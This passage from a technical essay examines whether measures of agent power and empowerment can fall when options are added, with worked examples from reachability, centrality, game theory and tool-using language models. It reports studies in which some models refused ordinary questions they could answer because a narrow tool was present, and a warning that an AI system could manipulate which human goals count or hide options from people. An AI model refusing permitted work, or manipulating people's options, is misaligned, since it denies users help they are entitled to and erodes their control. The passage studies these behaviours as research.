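Krakovna and colleagues' earlier measure, *relative reachability*, averages over states without running into most of these problems. They designed it to stop an agent from causing side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way to its goal. At each step, the agent loses some reward in proportion to

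d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0), summing over all states x.

Here s is the current state, |S| is the number of states, and s′ is a *baseline*. In their preferred version, the baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing on its last step. The penalty adds up how much harder each state has become to reach. Improvements count as zero, so the agent can't offset making one state harder to reach by making another easier to reach.

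A worked example of relative reachability has two vases and four states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. With no discounting, an agent that breaks the first vase can no longer reach two of the four states, so its penalty is 1/2. If it had broken both, the penalty would be 3/4. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, would be 1 in both cases, so it would not discourage breaking the second vase along with the first. In a grid world where a box blocked the agent's way, agents with the simpler penalty pushed the box into a corner, where it was stuck permanently, while agents with relative reachability took a longer path that kept the box movable.

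Relative reachability avoids the growing list because s and s′ belong to the same world and the agent compares them target by target. If the agent can reach every state from s as surely and as soon as from s′, every term is zero, however many states there are. Krakovna and colleagues considered penalising a loss of empowerment instead, but empowerment doesn't identify which states the agent can reach. If an agent blocked one exit from the hub's left room and opened another, its two-step empowerment would still be 4 bits, but relative reachability would count the blocked exit as a loss.

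The size of the penalty still depends on the number of states. Taking an exit from the left room, rather than staying, closes off the room and seven final states. The penalty for this is 8/19, or 0.421, in the original building and 8/29, or 0.276, with the corridor, although the agent loses access to the same places. With a fixed task reward, the penalty would therefore be less likely to deter an agent in the larger building. Krakovna and colleagues tuned the penalty's weight separately for each test world, trying values from 0.1 to 300, which would compensate for such differences.

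Relative reachability can also penalise an agent for adding an option. Suppose an agent in the hub can permanently install the closet door. The model then has 39 states, 19 for the building without the door and 20 for the building with it. Before installing the door, the agent can reach all 39. Afterward, it can reach only 20, so the penalty is 19/39, or nearly half. Installing the door removes the agent's ability to be in a building without one, so it is not a pure addition. The penalty may be appropriate for limiting side effects, since the owner might not want the door, but it would be strange for a measure of power to count this as a loss.

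One of Krakovna and colleagues' extensions reduces the effect by giving an agent partial credit for reaching states close to the target, by some measure of distance. If the left room counts as nearly the same place whether or not the hub has a third door, losing the old version lowers the average very little. They also suggest giving some states more weight, or using a set of representative states. Either would work for measuring power too, if the weights or the set stayed fixed when the builder added a door.

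### Adding up goals

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, start from axioms that rule out a mean over goals. They want to build AI systems that protect people's power, so they need a score for how much power a person has. A goal g is a set of states in which the person has what they want. The person's capability C for that goal is the discounted chance of attaining it:

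- If the person is already in g, C is 1.
- If the person is in a final state outside g, C is 0.
- Otherwise, C is γ times its expected value in the next state.

The expectation depends on a model of how the person would act if they had that goal, and of how everyone else would act. For a person who always takes the best route to a single state, C is the same as discounted reachability. Individual power is then

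I = log₂ Σ C^ζ, summing over all possible goals.

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favors reliability. Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2, so two goals the person is sure to attain add 2 to the sum, while four goals that each have a 50% chance of success add only 1.

Three of their axioms say that the score depends only on how many goals have each value of C, that it rises continuously with each value, and that a goal for which two states tie doesn't affect which state ranks higher. By a theorem of the economist Gérard Debreu, the score for n goals must then have the form

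Fₙ(Σ fₙ(C))

for some increasing functions Fₙ and fₙ. So far, a mean is allowed. It is the case where fₙ leaves C unchanged and Fₙ divides the sum by n.

The fourth axiom requires a person's power to stay the same when a goal they have no chance of attaining is added. The same F and f must therefore apply to any number of goals, and f(0) must be zero. A mean can't meet this condition because its divisor grows with the number of goals. Adding a goal with C = 0 to a list of n goals multiplies the mean by n/(n + 1). This is why the left room's mean fell from 9/19 to 9/29 when the builder added ten cells that nobody in the room could reach.

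Unreachable goals also help to settle the rest of the formula. Heitzig and Potham require that reducing all capabilities by the same factor never change which of two states ranks higher. Only powers, negative powers and logarithms meet this requirement. Negative powers and logarithms are undefined at zero, which is the capability for an unreachable goal, so f must be a power of C. The preference for reliability makes the exponent greater than 1. The outer logarithm comes from requiring that a person's power in two unconnected situations add up.

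For worlds that branch like a tree, as the hub example does, Heitzig and Potham suggest treating every state as a goal. If the person chooses well and nothing is left to chance, the score can then be worked out backward from the final states:

2^I(s) = 1 + γ^ζ · Σ 2^I(s′), summing over the states s′ one step from s.

A final state gives 1. With γ = 0.9 and ζ = 2, each room gives 1 + 0.81 × 8 = 7.48, and the hub gives 1 + 0.81 × (7.48 + 7.48) = 13.12.

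| Individual power, in bits | Original | With closet | With corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 3.71 | 3.80 | 4.08 |
| Left room | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.90 |

The score rises at the hub and stays the same in the left room, as it should. But the axiom about unreachable goals guarantees only that new goals don't lower the score. The capabilities for the old goals must not fall either. They don't fall for a person who chooses well, but they can fall for one who makes more mistakes when there are more options.

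A sum has its own drawback, since it grows when a modeler describes the same world in more detail. Suppose the modeler splits one final state into ten, according to which of ten chairs the person sits in. Individual power at the hub rises from 3.71 bits to 4.25, a larger increase than adding the corridor would cause. Mean reachability falls only slightly, from 0.829 to 0.823. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals come in many more variations than others, which can distort the score. Treating each state as a goal prevents anyone from padding the list of goals separately, but someone still has to decide what counts as a state.

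They also suggest replacing the sum with an expected value as the AI system learns what a person wants. This could bring back the original problem. If every state were equally likely to be the person's goal, the hub's score would fall from −0.53 bits in the original building to −0.78 with the corridor. An expected value is sure to avoid this only if opening a door doesn't shift belief away from goals the person could already attain. That is hard to guarantee for a system that learns from people, since a new café may well change where they want to go.

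### Links in a network

Network researchers have a similar problem with *centrality*, a score for how important a node is. In *Axioms for Centrality*, Boldi and Vigna (2013) propose an axiom called *score monotonicity*, which says that adding a link from x to y must raise the score of y. This is the strict form of option inclusion with every link reversed, since most centrality scores count routes into a node and an agent cares about routes out.

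*Closeness* is 1 divided by the sum of the distances to y from all the nodes that can reach it. *Harmonic centrality* adds the reciprocals of these distances, so a node at distance d contributes 1/d and a node that can't reach y contributes nothing.

Boldi and Vigna's counterexample for closeness needs only three nodes. At first, z links to y and x links to nothing, so the closeness of y is 1/1 = 1. After x gains a link to y, the distances sum to 2 and closeness drops to 1/2. It drops because the formula left x out before the link existed and now adds its distance to the sum, even though x is as near to y as it could be. The harmonic centrality of y rises from 1 to 2.

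In the 1970s, the sociologist Nan Lin tried to repair closeness by multiplying it by the square of the number of nodes that can reach y, including y itself. Boldi and Vigna found that Lin's score can also fall. All three scores behave differently in the hub example if we count routes out of the hub.

| Centrality of the hub | Original | With closet | With corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | 1/34 | 1/35 | 1/89 |
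| Lin's index | 10.62 | 11.43 | 9.45 |
| Harmonic centrality | 10 | 11 | 12.93 |

Closeness falls for both the closet and the corridor. Lin's index rises for the closet and falls for the corridor, as mean discounted reachability does. Harmonic centrality is a plain sum, so it rises for both.

*Properties and Expressivity of Linear Geometric Centralities* (2025) considers sums in which each node contributes an amount that depends only on its distance. It shows that a new link always raises such a sum if and only if the amounts are never negative, never increase with distance, and are smaller at distance two than at distance one. Both 1/d and γᵈ meet these conditions for γ between 0 and 1, so a new link always raises the sum of discounted reachabilities too.

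*PageRank* is the score Google's founders devised for web pages. Each node divides its score equally among the nodes it links to, and every node also receives a small fixed amount. A page's PageRank is roughly the share of time a web surfer would spend on it by following links at random and occasionally jumping to a random page. Boldi and Vigna prove that when links go one way, a new link from x to y always raises y's PageRank, as long as x's PageRank was above zero.

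*Monotonicity in Undirected Networks* (Boldi, Furia and Vigna, 2022) shows that when links go both ways, as friendships do, a new link can lower the PageRank of one of the two people it joins. For example, in a network of twelve people, ten are all friends with one another, while the other two, Yann and Zoe, are friends only with each other. If the surfer follows a link 85 per cent of the time, everyone has a PageRank of 1/12, or 0.083. Then Yann befriends Xenia, one of the ten. Xenia's score rises to 0.110, but Yann's falls to 0.051. Yann and Zoe used to pass score only to each other. Now Yann gives Xenia half of what he passes on, and she gives him only a tenth of what she passes on.

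Yann can now reach eleven people instead of one, and his harmonic centrality rises from 1 to 6.5. His closeness falls from 1 to 0.05, but only because the two groups were separate. In a connected network of two-way links, everyone can already reach everyone else, so a new link can only shorten distances, and closeness rises for both friends. PageRank can still fall in such a network, and Boldi, Furia and Vigna construct examples where it does for every link-following probability strictly between 0 and 1.

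They also tested PageRank on a network of about two million film actors, linking those who had appeared in the same film. In about 4 per cent of the pairs they sampled, a new film together would have broken score monotonicity or lowered an actor's position relative to others. Working with Meryl Streep, for example, would have lowered the PageRank of the little-known Yasuhiro Tsushima.

A node can fall in the ranking even when its score rises. In one example network, a new link raises a node's harmonic centrality from 90.40 to 91.92, but it also creates shortcuts that raise other nodes from 89.78 to 92.08, putting them ahead. Boldi, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2023) later proved in *Score and Rank Semi-Monotonicity for Closeness, Betweenness and Harmonic Centrality* that, for closeness and harmonic centrality, at least one end of a new two-way link always stays ahead of the nodes it was ahead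 of before. Option inclusion doesn't guarantee this, because it concerns only what an agent can do, not whether others gain more from the same new option.

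## Agents that choose badly and rivals who respond

Opening a closet lowers a random walker's score because the walker may wander in, while a person who always chooses well can ignore the closet. Most real agents are somewhere in between, because they try to pick the best option but sometimes miss it, and adding options can make them miss it more often. Other people may also change their behavior once an agent gains an option. In both cases the new option can leave the agent worse off, so a drop in the score may be accurate.

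### The lottery ticket

Maximum-based scores are calculated as if the agent always chooses perfectly, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that this can give strange results. For example, there is a policy under which you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery.

They therefore define a version of POWER for agents that choose imperfectly. Let pol be a rule that takes a reward function and a discount rate and returns the policy the agent would in fact follow, which is roughly the best one it knows about. *Suboptimal POWER* puts the value of that policy, V_pol, where the earlier formula had optimal value:

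POWER_pol(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V_pol(s, γ) − R(s)]

If pol always returns an optimal policy, this is ordinary POWER.

The example has five final outcomes and an astronomical number of actions. From the starting state, half the actions lead left and half lead right. On the left, half the actions lead to outcome 1 and half to outcome 2. On the right, one action leads to outcome 3, one leads to outcome 4, and the rest lead to outcome 5. An agent that learns by trying actions at random soon finds outcomes 1, 2 and 5, but it has almost no chance of finding 3 or 4. With independent uniform rewards and γ = 1, its score depends on how much it has learned.

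| The agent's policy | Suboptimal POWER at the start |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | 1/2 |
| Picks the best of outcomes 1, 2 and 5 | 3/4 |
| Picks the best of all five outcomes | 5/6 |

What the agent knows also changes which side gives it more POWER. A perfect agent has a POWER of 3/4 on the right, where it can choose among three outcomes, and 2/3 on the left. An agent that can't find the rare actions still has 2/3 on the left but only 1/2 on the right, where it always ends up in outcome 5.

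The random policy scores 1/2 however many options there are. It ignores the reward function, so it earns the mean reward wherever it goes, and adding a branch with the same mean doesn't change its average. This score is useless as a measure of power, since an agent locked in a study also gets 1/2.

Ignorance alone need not make the score fall. If the builder adds a million actions that the agent doesn't know about, the agent can still reach the best of the three outcomes it can find. A maximum-based score can also describe this agent. The lottery looks odd only because the model lets a policy use the winning number. If the agent can't see the number, its policy can't depend on it, and the best available policy in a lottery with a million tickets wins one time in a million. In the five-outcome example, the maximum over policies that use only what the agent can observe is almost exactly 3/4.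 Adding options without changing the agent's information still can't lower that maximum.

Mistakes are harder to deal with, because an agent may know about the best option and still choose another.

### Menus that are too long

Heitzig and Potham build mistakes into their score for a person's power, which adds up the person's capability for each goal, raised to an exponent ζ, and takes the logarithm. Their Proposition 7 concerns a menu of k items, each of which satisfies a different goal. The person is *Boltzmann-rational*, which here means that they pick each wrong item 1/e^β times as often as the one they want. A higher β means a more accurate person. The chance of getting the intended item is then

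e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

and, without discounting, the person's power in bits is

I = log₂ k + ζ · log₂ [e^β / (e^β + k − 1)]

The first term grows as the menu offers more goals. The second falls as each goal becomes harder to attain. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives a peak near

k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

With β = 2 and ζ = 2, the peak is at about six items.

| Items on the menu | Chance of the intended item | Individual power, in bits | Empowerment, in bits |
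|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 1.09 | 2.58 |
| 20 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 4.32 |
| 100 | 0.07 | −1.05 | 6.64 |

With 41 or more items, the score is below zero, so the person has less power by this measure than with a single item. Empowerment keeps rising because it does not depend on how often the person picks the wrong item.

The fall depends on the exponent as well as on the mistakes. With ζ = 1, the sum inside the logarithm never falls as the menu grows. It is 1.76 for two items, 3.58 for six and 5.60 for twenty, and it approaches 7.39. An exponent above 1 gives more weight to a few reliable goals than to many unreliable ones, and a longer menu adds goals but makes each one less reliable.

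The size of the best menu also depends heavily on β. At β = 2, the person picks the wrong one of two items 12 per cent of the time. At β = 5, they do so less than 1 per cent of the time, and the best menu has about 147 items.

The arrangement of the options also affects power, though the formula leaves it out. Suppose the 20 items come in four groups of five, and the person chooses a group, and then an item, as accurately as they would choose from an ordinary menu of that length. They now get the intended item 46 per cent of the time instead of 28, and their power rises from 0.65 bits to 2.09, well above the best possible score for a single list. So the long menu reduces power because of how the person has to search it, and grouping the items can raise power without removing any.

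Suboptimal POWER can fall for the same reason, even without an exponent. An agent with β = 2 might aim for the best of k endings and, when it misses, be equally likely to get any of the others. With independent uniform rewards and γ = 1, its score is k/(k + 1) times the average of 1 and its chance of hitting the target. This score peaks at 0.687 with five endings and falls toward 1/2 as more are added. If the agent chooses directly among the endings in the hub example, adding the closet lowers its score from 0.626 to 0.621, although it raises a perfect agent's POWER.

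A new option dilutes these scores as it does a random walker's, but the weights come from a model of how the agent chooses. Whether a lower score reflects a real loss of power depends on whether that model is accurate.

### Language models with tools they don't need

Researchers can test this directly in agents built on language models by adding a tool without changing the task. In the best-controlled experiment of this kind, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, asked six models the same 500 questions with and without a single useless tool. The questions covered ten subjects, and each question had one checkable answer that the models could be expected to know but that lay just outside what the tool could do. For example, the models had to find an indefinite integral when the tool could compute only definite ones, or name the capital of Australia when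 the tool looked up data such as current populations. Nobody told the models to use the tool or to avoid it.

Without the tool, the models answered 98.2 per cent of the questions correctly. With it, they answered 63.5 per cent.

| Correct answers, per cent | No tool | Useless tool | Useless tool and a short instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4 | 23.4 | 64.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6 | 59.4 | 93.8 |
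| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 65.6 | 93.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8 | 94.6 | 95.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6 | 100.0 | 97.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8 | 38.0 | 83.6 |
| All six | 98.2 | 63.5 | 88.0 |

Every answer the models had given before was still available and still correct, so no maximum-based score could have fallen. But the performance of four of the six models fell a long way.

Unnecessary tool calls don't account for all of the models' failures. Llama 3.3 called the tool when it shouldn't have in 76 per cent of trials, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in fewer than 8 per cent and still lost three-quarters of its answers. In one case, Gemini correctly named the anemometer, an instrument for measuring wind speed, when it had no tool, but with a weather lookup available it replied that it could only provide weather information. Paturi and colleagues conclude that some models treat a narrow tool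 as a limit on what they are allowed to answer.

The last column of the table supports that reading. Paturi and colleagues added a few lines telling the models that tools are optional and don't restrict which questions they may answer, and this recovered most of the lost answers. But on separate questions that needed the tool, GPT-OSS 20B used it 72 per cent of the time with the instruction, down from 94 per cent without it.

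The experiment is narrow. It tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on short factual questions, with one tool at a time. Each model answered each question once per condition, and another language model marked the answers.

Results for longer tasks are mixed. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which models called functions less accurately as the list of tools grew or as similar tools were added. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 47 office, shopping and finance tasks, some of which needed more than 30 different tools, and varied the number of irrelevant tools up to a full set of over 300. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did markedly worse with the full set, but Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4 largely did not.

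A smaller comparison in *Eta Given Delta* (2026) suggests the same for newer models. Two agents each attempted 25 tasks with one useful tool and two useless ones. Removing the useless tools raised GPT-5.3-Codex's success rate from 32 to 36 per cent, a difference of one task, and left Gemini 3.1 Pro's at 36 per cent. Removing the useful tool as well lowered the rates to 24 and 20 per cent respectively.

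Shortening the list can also do more harm than the clutter did. When Li and colleagues showed Gemini 3 Flash only the 30 tools whose descriptions best matched the task, its success rate was 13 per cent, against 55 per cent with the full list. Claude Opus 4's rate was 11 per cent with the short list and 42 per cent with the full one. The short list probably did worse because the filter left out tools needed for intermediate steps that the task description didn't mention.

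So adding options does make some agents perform worse. The loss ranges from none to most of an agent's performance, and a few lines of text can undo much of it.

### Should the score fall?

Heitzig and Potham want a measure of power that can fall when options are added. An AI system that maximised empowerment would offer people as many options as it could. Someone who opens a settings page with thousands of entries and can't find the right one has gained little from the others. A score that accounts for mistakes would lead the system to offer many options, but not so many that they overwhelm people.

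Such a score can also reward a system for asking for confirmation. In another example from Heitzig and Potham, a person wants an AI system to do either A or B and gives the wrong order 10 per cent of the time. If the system obeys the first order, the person's capability for either goal is 0.891, assuming that discounting reduces it by 1 per cent per step. If the system asks for one confirmation, and starts again when the person doesn't confirm, capability rises to 0.964. A second confirmation would lower it slightly, to 0.958, because it adds delay and more chances for error. A system that maximised empowerment would have no reason to ask, because empowerment doesn't account for mistakes. Heitzig and Potham add that β may depend on the situation, which would reward a system for putting people in a position to choose well.

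The opposing argument is that a person's options and their skill in using them are different things, and a single number doesn't show which has changed. Heitzig and Potham's own formula can separate the two. If the person never made mistakes, individual power would be log₂ k, or 2.58 bits with six items and 4.32 with twenty. Mistakes reduce this by 1.49 bits with six items and 3.67 with twenty. Going from six to twenty therefore adds 1.74 bits of options and 2.18 bits of losses through mistakes. Someone who sees only the resulting 0.44-bit fall in the total can't tell whether the person lost options or gained more than they could handle.

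The distinction matters most when a system acts on the score. Hiding 14 of the 20 items raises the person's power from 0.65 bits to 1.09. The formula gives the same result whichever 14 the system hides, because the score depends only on how many goals the person can attain and how reliably. If one of the hidden items is the one they want, their chance of getting it drops from 28 per cent to zero. A system that models people as careless would hide more items, based on that model. Heitzig and Potham warn that errors in such a model could lead to "wishful thinking". Sorting the items into groups would have raised the score further without hiding anything, but a system might not have that option or might not find it.

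A score that includes skill is also risky for judging how much power an AI system has. Judged by its answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite seemed much less capable with the extra tool, yet a short instruction brought back 41 percentage points. An evaluator worried about what a system might do should consider abilities that a better prompt or more training could bring out. A maximum-based score includes them. It may overstate what the system can do today, but for this purpose overstating is safer than understating.

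Turner and colleagues' suboptimal POWER is useful alongside ordinary POWER. They describe two ways for a limited agent to gain power. It can learn better policies, or it can move to a state where the policies it already knows achieve more. When suboptimal POWER falls after a pure addition, the fall correctly reflects how well the agent will do, but not what it could do. Because "ability" covers both in everyday speech, reporting two numbers is safer than arguing over which one to call power.

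### An option that invites a rival

Even an agent that never makes a mistake can be worse off with an extra option if someone else knows about it. Suppose a company has a market to itself and earns 2. A rival then considers entering.

- If the rival stays out, the company earns 2 and the rival earns 0.
- If the rival enters and the company fights it with a price war, the company earns 0 and the rival loses 1.
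- If the rival enters and the company accommodates it, each earns 1.

Suppose the company can't accommodate, perhaps because its owners have ordered it to match any price. The rival expects a price war and stays out, so the company earns 2. If the owners then drop the order, the rival enters, because it can predict that the company would rather accommodate and earn 1 than fight and earn 0. Threatening a price war doesn't help, because the rival knows the company wouldn't start one. The company's *equilibrium value*, meaning what it earns when each side chooses its best move and correctly predicts the other's, has fallen from 2 to 1.

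The company's old action works as before, since a price war still leaves it with 0 if the rival enters. The rival's behavior has changed, as the company's best result against each fixed move by the rival shows.

| The company's best result | Can only fight | Can also accommodate |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | 2 | 2 |
| Rival enters | 0 | 1 |

With the rival's behavior held fixed, this is a pure addition, so the value in neither row falls. The equilibrium value falls because the rival moves from the first row to the second.

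Negotiators use the same effect on purpose. A reader asked Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI who has extended POWER to situations with several agents, about a used-car sale in which both sides would settle for any price between $5,000 and $10,000. The buyer publicly commits to paying no more than $5,000, in a way that the seller can verify. The seller's best move is then to accept $5,000, so the buyer seems to have gained power by giving up options.

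Harris replied that the outcome depends on the context, but that being able to make such a commitment is a valuable option. In one of his experiments, an agent could trap another in a dead-end corridor only by standing at the entrance, which limited its own movements. The agent valued this ability but preferred positions that kept its own options open.

Harris's point also applies to the entry game. If the company could publicly give up the option of accommodating before the rival moves, it would do so, the rival would stay out, and the company would earn 2 again. The ability to commit is itself an added option, and here it raises the company's equilibrium value. Gaining an option can therefore raise or lower an agent's equilibrium value, depending on what others know and when they move.

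### What an agent can guarantee

One can keep other players in the model and still have a score that never falls, by asking what the agent could be sure of whatever the others did. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, uses such a score for a person who takes advice from an AI system. The system can only send messages, and the person does what the messages direct some fraction ε of the time. The rest of the time they follow a policy of their own that doesn't depend on the messages. The *guaranteed value* of a situation x, for a utility function u, is

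W(x, ε) = max over π of [ min over σ of V(x, ε) ]

Here π is the person's own policy, σ is the system's rule for choosing messages, and V is the resulting value under u. The person chooses the policy with the best worst case. Oberman treats a person's power as the whole collection of guaranteed values, one for each utility function, rather than as their average.

Replacing the AI system with any other player gives a general score, which can't fall for much the same reason that optimal value can't. Suppose the other players have the same moves as before, with the same results against the agent's old policies. Then each old policy still has the same worst case, and the agent can still choose the policy whose worst case is best. The others may respond to the new option, but this can't lower the score, because the minimum already covers every response they could make.

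In the entry game, the company that can only fight has a guaranteed value of 0, since the rival might enter. Adding the option to accommodate raises the guaranteed value to 1. Adding the option to commit in advance leaves it at 1, because the company doesn't have to commit.

| The company's options | Equilibrium value | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|
| Fight | 2 | 0 |
| Fight or accommodate | 1 | 1 |
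| Fight or accommodate, with the choice to commit first | 2 | 1 |

Oberman also subtracts guaranteed value from the best the person can get against the messages the system actually sends, and calls the difference a credit for benevolence. The person gets this extra value only as long as the system goes on helping. The same subtraction can be applied to the entry game, although the rival isn't benevolent. When the company can only fight, it earns 2, all of which depends on the rival staying away. When it can accommodate, it earns less, but none of that depends on what the rival decides.

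Oberman's reason for taking the worst case comes from political philosophy. In the republican tradition, as Philip Pettit describes it, a person is unfree if someone else could interfere with them at will, even if that never happens. A servant is therefore unfree even if their master is kind. On this view, a company that survives only because a rival has chosen not to enter its market is in a weak position, however well it is doing.

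The guarantee holds only if the added option gives the other side nothing new. That condition can fail in Oberman's own setting, because Oberman assumes that the AI system can recommend anything the person could do. Suppose the person has two options, worth 1 and 0.5, and follows the advice 30 per cent of the time. At worst, the system always recommends the second option, so the guaranteed value per round is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. If the person gains a third option worth 0, and the system can recommend it, the guaranteed value falls to 0.7. As with the door that also lets in burglars, the lower score is right, because the new option also gives the system a harmful recommendation to make.

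Worst-case scores can understate an agent's power. Suppose a safe opens only if two people turn their keys together. Giving someone one of the keys doesn't raise what they can guarantee, since the other keyholder may refuse, although in practice the two may open the safe every morning. Equilibrium value would reflect this gain. Predicting how an agent will fare among others therefore requires equilibrium value, even though it can fall when the agent gains an option.

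## How to test and repair a measure

Anyone planning to use a measure of power can check whether a pure addition could lower it, first by reading the formula and then by trying additions on small worlds. Four repairs fix most failures, but each has a drawback.

### Reading the formula

1. Write the score as a formula over the options at a state, whether these are visit distributions, actions or destinations. Include the rule by which the agent is supposed to choose among them.
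2. Mark every maximum, sum and mean.
3. For each mean, ask whether its weights change when the agent gains an option. If they do, the score can probably fall.

Means are easy to miss in a formula. Anything divided by the number of states or actions is a mean. Entropy is also a mean, so mutual information contains two of them. An expected value under a model of how the agent chooses is a mean weighted by the agent's choice probabilities. Heitzig and Potham's score contains this kind of mean, so it can fall on a long menu even though the outer part of its formula is a sum over goals.

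Shifting weights do no harm if the formula picks whichever weights make the score highest, as empowerment does.

Measures that use sums or maximums also need checking. A sum falls if the new term is negative. A maximum with a minus sign in front of it falls if the new option is better than all the others. The gap between the best and second-best options can fall too. A menu with options worth 10 and 4 has a gap of 6, and adding an option worth 9 cuts it to 1.

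### Four trial additions

The next step is to compute the score in a small world, such as the hub example, before and after four additions: a duplicate (a second door to the left room), a dead end (the closet), an action with a random result (the chute that drops the agent into either room), and a long corridor (ten cells).

| Score at the hub | Original | Duplicate | Closet | Chute | Corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
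| POWER, γ = 1 | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.944 | 0.941 | 0.944 |
| Two-step empowerment, bits | 4 | 4 | 4.09 | 4 | 4.09 |
| Two-step information with random moves, bits | 4 | 3.92 | 3.58 | 3.67 | 3.58 |
| Path entropy with random moves, bits | 4 | 3.92 | 3.58 | 4 | 3.58 |
| Mean reachability, γ = 0.9 | 0.829 | 0.829 | 0.833 | 0.829 | 0.746 |

The information carried by random moves falls in all four trials. Path entropy stays the same in the chute trial, because a random walker is still equally likely to follow any of the 16 old paths. Mean reachability falls only in the corridor trial, so someone who skipped it would think the measure was safe.

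The tester should compute the score at every old state, because it may fall at some states even if it doesn't fall where the agent gains the option, as happens with undiscounted mean reachability in the left room. The tester should also try several horizons, since a closet can raise path entropy over two steps and lower it over three. Both a good option and a poor one should be duplicated. If two options are worth 10 and 4, their mean is 7. A second copy of the 10 raises it to 8, while a second copy of the 4 lowers it to 6.

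### Random small worlds

Hand-picked trials only find the failures someone thought of, but a program can generate thousands of small worlds with random transition probabilities, add one random action to each, and compare the scores at every old state before and after. When a score falls, the tester should first confirm that the change was a pure addition, that the measure's settings stayed the same, and that the fall is larger than the numerical error. Algorithms for channel capacity, for example, stop near the maximum rather than exactly at it, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues computed capacity to within 10⁻⁸ nats.

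A single genuine fall shows that the measure violates option inclusion. A pass is weaker evidence, and how much weaker depends on the worlds tested. Random tests quickly expose the violation in a plain mean over options. If every option's worth is an independent uniform draw, a new option is below the mean of the old ones exactly half the time, so the chance that ten random additions all miss the problem is 1 in 1,024. The violation in path entropy is harder to detect. If every room off a two-door hub has at most three exits, adding a closet always raises two-step path entropy, so no number of tests on such worlds will reveal the problem.

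If none of 1,000 random additions lowers the score, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of additions would. But this bound applies only to worlds generated in the same way. Showing that the score never falls requires a proof, usually based on the fact that the agent could go on doing what it did before.

### Maximums, sums and fixed weights

The most direct repair is to take the maximum for each goal before averaging over goals, as POWER does. This requires solving a separate planning problem for every goal, and it counts choices that the agent may be too unskilled to make.

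Taking the mean first and then the maximum would also prevent a fall, but the score would be much less useful. In the earlier example of quiet and light, each old room is worth 6 on average over the two goals and the closet is worth 3, so the best average is 6 before and after the closet is added. A person could expect this value if they had to choose a room without knowing what they wanted. With independent uniform rewards, every final state is worth 1/2 on average, so at γ = 1 the hub would score the same as a locked study.

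One way to repair a measure that averages over destinations is to sum over them instead. Transport researchers have used such sums for decades. In *An Axiomatic Approach to the Measurement of Accessibility*, Weibull (1976) derived a general formula for how easily people can reach opportunities such as jobs from a given place, and applied it to the Stockholm region. The formula covers gravity potentials, which add up opportunities and give distant ones less weight. Summed discounted reachability has the same form as these potentials.

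A sum grows when a modeler splits one state into several, and it also needs a meaningful zero. If options worth 10 and 8 gain a third worth −3, the sum drops from 18 to 15. Adding 5 to every option's worth removes the fall, since the sum then rises from 28 to 30, but it also credits the agent for an option nobody would want. Summing reachability avoids this problem because zero means the agent can't reach the state.

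Fixing the weights on goals in advance also keeps the measure from falling, but a person who wants to sit in the new closet gains no measured power unless sitting there was already on the list of goals. Whoever writes the list also has a lot of influence over the result. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that an AI system rewarded for people's capabilities could manipulate which goals count, and they leave a repair to a companion paper.

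### Replacing a choice-weighted mean

Some scores weight each option by how likely the agent is to choose it. In the standard *logit* model, the probability of choosing an option worth x is proportional to e^(βx). This extends the earlier example of the Boltzmann-rational person to options of any worth. The average worth under these probabilities is the *Boltzmann-weighted mean*.

Set β to 1 and start with two options worth 1 each, so the mean is 1. After the agent gains an option worth 0, the mean is

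(e · 1 + e · 1 + 1 · 0) / (e + e + 1) = 5.437 / 6.437 = 0.845

The *log-sum-exp* uses the same exponentials but does not divide by their total:

L = (1/β) · ln Σ e^(βx)

The log-sum-exp rises from ln(2e) = 1.693 to ln(2e + 1) = 1.862. It always rises when an option is added, because each new option adds a positive term to the sum.

The log-sum-exp equals the Boltzmann-weighted mean plus 1/β times the entropy of the agent's choice, in nats. In the example, the mean falls by 0.155, but the entropy rises by 0.324, from 0.693 to 1.017.

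The choice between these two scores matters to people who plan bus and train lines. *A Unified Approach to Evaluation and Routing in Public Transport Systems* (Van Lieshout and Dalmeijer, 2022) describes travelers who choose between a 15-minute route and a slower one by the logit model with β = 0.22 per minute. A planner who judges the system by average travel time would want to make the slower route even slower, because more people would then switch to the fast one. Closing the slower route would lower the average further.

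| Minutes (lower is better) | Second route takes 20 | Second route takes 30 | No second route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average travel time | 16.2 | 15.5 | 15.0 |
| Perceived travel time (log-sum) | 13.7 | 14.8 | 15.0 |
| Fastest route | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |

Van Lieshout and Dalmeijer's *perceived travel time* is a log-sum-exp converted to minutes, and it gets worse when the second route slows down or closes. They call a measure *consistent* if travelers' behavior gives it the best possible value. Logit travelers minimise perceived travel time, which is their average travel time minus 1/β times the entropy of their choice. They don't minimise the average itself, since they would all have to take the fastest route. When a route opens, their choice probabilities shift to minimise perceived travel time, so the shift can't make it worse.

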